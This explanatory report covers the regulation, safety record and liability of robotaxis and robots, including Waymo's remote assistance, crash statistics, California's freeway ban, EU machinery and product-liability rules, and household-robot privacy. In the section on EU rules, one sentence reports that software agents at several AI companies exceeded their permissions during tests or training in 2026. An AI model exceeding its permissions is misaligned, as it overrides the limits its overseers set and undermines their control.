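Before companies can put robots in streets and homes, they have to satisfy safety regulators and be ready to pay for injuries. Rules written for chatbots don't transfer well to robots, because a robot's mistake can injure someone before anyone notices it. If a chatbot wrongly tells the owner of a washing machine that the water has drained, the owner can look through the glass door before opening the filter. A robot that makes the same mistake may open the filter itself and scald someone with hot water.

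A careless repairer endangers one customer at a time, but a company's robots all run the same software, so a bad update can give thousands of them the same fault overnight. The company can send out a correction just as quickly if it finds the fault in time.

An off switch, the usual last resort, works badly for robots with legs. When someone cuts the power to a factory arm, its brakes lock and hold it in place, but a two-legged robot falls over. If a 60-kilogram humanoid's centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases as much energy as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 4.8 metres. To stop safely, the robot has to kneel or sit down first, which requires working control software, and that software may be what has failed.

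### How a robotaxi gets permission

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are the fullest test so far of how governments handle robots among people. The largest American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

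In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, and the states decide who or what may drive them. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and require recalls. Most states let companies test robotaxis and then offer rides to the public with little oversight.

California is stricter. According to Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must first allow the cars on the road, and the Public Utilities Commission must then allow the company to charge fares. In the summer of 2026, Waymo had only the first permission for its new model, the Ojai, so passengers could ride free. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left more than 60 Waymo cars stuck in traffic, the commission had asked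 how the company handles emergencies. It had also asked how Waymo stops children from riding alone, which is illegal in California.

The commission approved Waymo's application to expand across 18 counties in August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). Three months later, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

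New York has so far refused to allow any driverless service. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Refusing protects residents from the cars' mistakes, but if the cars crash less often than human drivers, it also results in more crashes, though nobody can identify the people who would have avoided them.

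### What the remote staff do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff answer questions from a car and suggest what to do, but don't drive it or watch it continuously. The car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. Waymo's published figures imply that its agents could spend less than two minutes on the average ride, even if they were never idle. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the company provided more than 400,000 rides a week. So Waymo's cars do nearly all of the driving themselves, although a few seconds of help may still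 determine whether a trip is safe.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and the company requires them to hold a local driving licence rather than an American one. Signals take about 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the overseas staff, compared with 150 milliseconds within the United States. A car moving at 65 miles an hour covers seven metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay would be a serious problem for someone steering remotely, but much less of one for someone responding to a query from a stopped car. Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 miles an hour, and the company gave Markey's office no figures for its signal delay.

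Remote advice can go wrong even when there is plenty of time. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin, Texas, in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, as Texas law requires. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out.

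Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. But the car had correctly stopped before a remote agent's error led it to go, which weakens the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software after incidents with school buses, but the update couldn't prevent such an error. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has since asked NHTSA to investigate the use of remote staff.

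The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses pick up and drop off children, and Waymo declined. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what evidence should make a company suspend service when its software keeps committing an offence that would get a human driver a ticket. States take licences away from people who offend repeatedly, but a software driver operates thousands of cars, so a regulator has to consider the miles driven as well as the number of violations.

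### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower. These figures count any injury to anyone involved, regardless of fault.

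| Type of crash with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

Waymo calculates the human injury rate from police records for ordinary streets, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises that rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

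The result has also been stable as the fleet has grown. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier comparison found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged which ones a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but it includes crashes that only damaged property.

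*Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the institute's study, also helps explain the weakest row in the table. It reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. In most of Waymo's remaining rear-end crashes, then, the other driver probably hit the Waymo, which better driving by the robotaxi can only partly prevent.

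AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo's own newer figures for Austin show 84% fewer crashes with injuries.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limitations that the IIHS researchers acknowledge. The cars didn't drive on freeways without a human driver during the study, and they often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo had no occupants. Empty cars lower the injury figures even if they are no better at avoiding crashes, but this can't explain why Waymo hits far fewer pedestrians and cyclists.

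Deaths are too rare to compare yet. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have about three over 271 million miles. A difference of one or two could easily be chance. Comparisons with other robotaxi companies are even harder because, as Electrek points out, federal rules require companies to report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but a company with a worse record would have less reason to do so.

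### A child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran into the road from behind a tall SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child got up and had only minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 miles an hour to 6 before the impact (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). The company's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. An impact at that speed carries more than five times the energy of one at 6.

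The model compares how quickly the car and a person would have braked, but it assumes the same starting speed for both. A careful driver might have passed a row of parked cars more slowly while parents were dropping off their children. If so, the car was going too fast, even though it reacted better than a person would have. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations.

### The ban from California's freeways

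Waymo's biggest regulatory problem in 2026 was that its cars kept driving into freeway lanes that road crews had closed, though no injuries were reported. The company paused freeway rides in May, recalled about 3,900 robotaxis in June, and later resumed the rides. On November 5, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, on a different freeway, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

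Waymo then changed where its cars could operate to keep them away from closures. Three days later, three more cars drove through lanes closed with cones, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). On November 11, the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from California's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that it has fixed the problem. Although the order applies only in California, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every other state too. It also recalled about 4,500 cars.

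Only 11 cars had entered closed lanes since the start of October, but Waymo had to recall thousands because they all used the same software. The repeated failures also show that updating every car at once doesn't help much until engineers understand the fault.

The crash comparison could not have shown this, because it covers only ordinary streets and a car that drives between road workers without touching anyone doesn't count as a crash. A driver can have a very good average record and still behave dangerously in one rare situation, so the DMV could reasonably ban the cars from freeways while still allowing them on the streets where the evidence is good.

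### Europe's rules for machines that learn

A humanoid or a robot arm needs no driving permit, but in the EU its maker has to show that it meets safety requirements before selling it. A new Machinery Regulation will set these requirements from January 20, 2027. *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a notice from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), explains that the regulation adds requirements for AI-driven and autonomous machines because earlier law did not cover them adequately.

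Makers can assess most machines themselves, but a European Parliament summary lists six categories that an outside body has to check. Two of them concern safety functions, which protect people by, for example, detecting a person's hand and stopping the robot's arm, when those functions have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning".

Intertek (2025), a product-testing company, reads "self-evolving" to include a network that learned in the factory and has not changed since, though the phrase could mean only systems that keep learning after their sale. Intertek benefits from a broad reading because it earns money from testing. But regulators worry that nobody can fully predict what a trained network will do, and that risk remains after training stops.

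A maker can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping the learned part out of the safety function. The network decides how to grip the filter cap, while a separate laser scanner with simple, fixed rules slows the robot when a person comes close. The network then doesn't trigger the outside body's check. This is much harder with a humanoid. If it uses a learned network to balance, that network also keeps it from falling on someone, and a scanner can't do that job.

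The regulation also requires that an autonomous machine's control system not carry out actions beyond its defined task and space, and that people be able to correct the machine at any time. Software that makes safety decisions must log them in records that are kept for a year. The task is easy to define for a robot that loads parts from a tray, but hard to define for a general-purpose robot sold to do whatever its owner asks. The maker of a general-purpose robot may have to list the chores it is allowed to do.

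Hackers who break into a connected robot may be able to move it as well as watch through its cameras, so makers must also build in "protection against corruption", as the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* describes it. In 2026, software agents at several AI companies exceeded their permissions during tests or training, which is another reason to enforce a robot's limits outside the model that controls it.

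The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy testing. For AI built into regulated products, the EU has postponed these duties from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. So for at least the first 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, makers of robots that use machine learning will mainly have to follow that regulation.

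### Standards for arms, and for robots that can fall

Laws like these set general aims, and technical standards turn them into measurable requirements. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but it is often the easiest way for a maker to prove that a machine is safe, and a court may treat ignoring one as carelessness.

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for its installation in a workplace. The second part, revised in 2025, now limits the force and pressure a robot may exert when it touches or strikes a person working beside it. An installer has to consider the whole job, including whatever the robot is holding, because an arm that is safe with a towel may not be safe with a knife. The limits apply however the robot learned its movements, so a company can meet them by capping how fast a learned controller moves the robot.

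None of this deals properly with robots falling over. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stays upright without having to balance. When a new standard was proposed, BSI, the British standards body, said that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, and ISO 13482, for personal-care robots, doesn't cover factories.

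ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, with several rounds of comments and votes to go. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, describes a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website, estimates 2027.

The draft standard covers only workplaces that keep the public out, so it won't apply to a humanoid making beds in someone's home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A humanoid that walks by itself in the morning and under remote control in the afternoon could therefore be covered for only part of the day, though its risk of falling would be much the same.

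### The United States and China

No American law requires federal approval before a company sells a humanoid robot. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of serious known hazards, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous household products after they reach the market. Neither rule sets a test for learned behaviour, so a robot's maker or user decides how much testing is enough and may have to defend that decision in court. As with robotaxis, the maker mostly judges its own machine, and regulators intervene when something goes wrong.

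China is writing standards specifically for humanoids. *Standards and Regulations*, from the trade website Robot Today, describes a 2026 framework called HEIS as the only complete national standard for them, though "complete" is probably too strong because many of the standards it organises still have to be written. Robot Today also contrasts the North American approach, which certifies the workplace where a robot is used, with a Chinese one that certifies the robot's intelligence. This difference could matter for learned robots. Certifying a workplace works well when a robot does one job at one station, but a general-purpose robot changes jobs and rooms. A direct test of its abilities would be more useful, if anyone can design one that predicts how it will behave somewhere new.

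### Who pays when a robot injures someone

Suppose a humanoid robot works in a hotel laundry in the EU. It asks a remote operator whether a washing machine has finished draining, and the operator wrongly answers yes. The robot opens the filter, and hot water scalds a cleaner.

The cleaner's strongest claim is probably against the robot's maker. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, an injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. They don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A robot that opens a hot machine because of one wrong answer, without checking its own sensors, might well count as defective. A court can also consider how the robot's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and the maker stays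 responsible for defects caused by the maker's later updates.

The company that developed the robot's AI model may be liable too. The directive treats software as a product, so a model built into a robot counts as a component. If the model was defective, the cleaner can claim the full amount from either the robot's maker or the model's developer, and the two companies can divide the cost between themselves. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied non-commercially, so a maker who builds a robot on such a model would have to pay alone.

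The installer's liability depends on whether it substantially changed the robot. If it followed the instructions, the cleaner would have to prove under national law that the installer was careless. If it made a substantial change, such as removing a temperature sensor that kept giving false alarms, it can legally count as the maker of the changed robot. Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that people who modify a machine must also assess its risks under the Machinery Regulation.

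The hotel has to provide a safe workplace and should have considered whether cleaners could stand next to the robot. In many countries, insurance for workplace accidents pays an injured employee no matter who was at fault. In the United States, an employee covered by this insurance usually can't sue the employer, so lawyers look for someone else to sue, often the maker of the machine.

The remote operator is unlikely to pay personally, because employers are generally liable for their staff's carelessness at work. If the operator works for the robot's maker, the maker faces a second claim for the same accident. If the operator works for a contractor abroad, the cleaner may find a claim against the contractor too expensive to pursue.

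All these claims depend on records, because a lawyer cannot point to a faulty line of code in a neural network. The companies hold the logs of what the robot sensed and what the operator answered, so the directive lets courts order them to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury.

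### When the AI only gave advice

Now suppose a chatbot tells the cleaner that the machine has drained, and the cleaner opens the filter. The injury is the same, but a person chose to act. A court would probably ask whether the cleaner was reasonable to trust the answer without checking the machine, and might reduce the compensation if not.

European law has long treated bad information differently from a bad product. In 2021, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful reaction. The court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the information, not the paper it was printed on.

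The new directive keeps that distinction, but chatbots fall on both sides of it, since the software is a product and the answer it produces is information. Courts will have to decide whether a false answer is more like a misprint or a fault in a machine. A business that offers a chatbot can also be liable under other rules. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount.

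If companies face less liability for advice than for action, they have a reason to make a person click to approve what a robot does. A robot could display "Open the filter?" and wait for someone to press a button, so that the owner seems to have made the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Whether a click should shift the liability depends on what the person could see and how long they had to decide. The agent in Michigan who answered "No" about the school bus had pictures from the car, while a homeowner who presses "OK" from the office may have less information than the robot.

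### Cameras and strangers at home

A household robot needs cameras to work, and it takes them into bedrooms and bathrooms. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that photographs taken by test versions of Roomba robot vacuums, including one of a woman on the toilet, had leaked onto social media. Contract workers had received the pictures to label objects in them for training. The manufacturer said that the people in the test had agreed to data collection, but agreeing to let a company improve its product does not mean expecting strangers to share the pictures.

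1X has said that owners of its NEO robot will have to approve a session before a remote operator can connect, and that they can put rooms off limits. These controls protect the person who set them up, but children, guests and cleaners haven't agreed to the session.

EU data-protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for collecting images of people, to collect no more than it needs and to tell people how it uses the images. A company that wants recordings to train its next model has a strong reason to keep more than a robot's chore requires. It could let owners have the chore done without contributing recordings to training, but it would lose some of its most useful data.

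Moving remote operators abroad makes them harder to supervise. Markey's office raised this concern about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, warning that foreign laws might apply to their work instead of American rules on security and data. Overseas operators of home robots would see more private images and could use the robots to open drawers.
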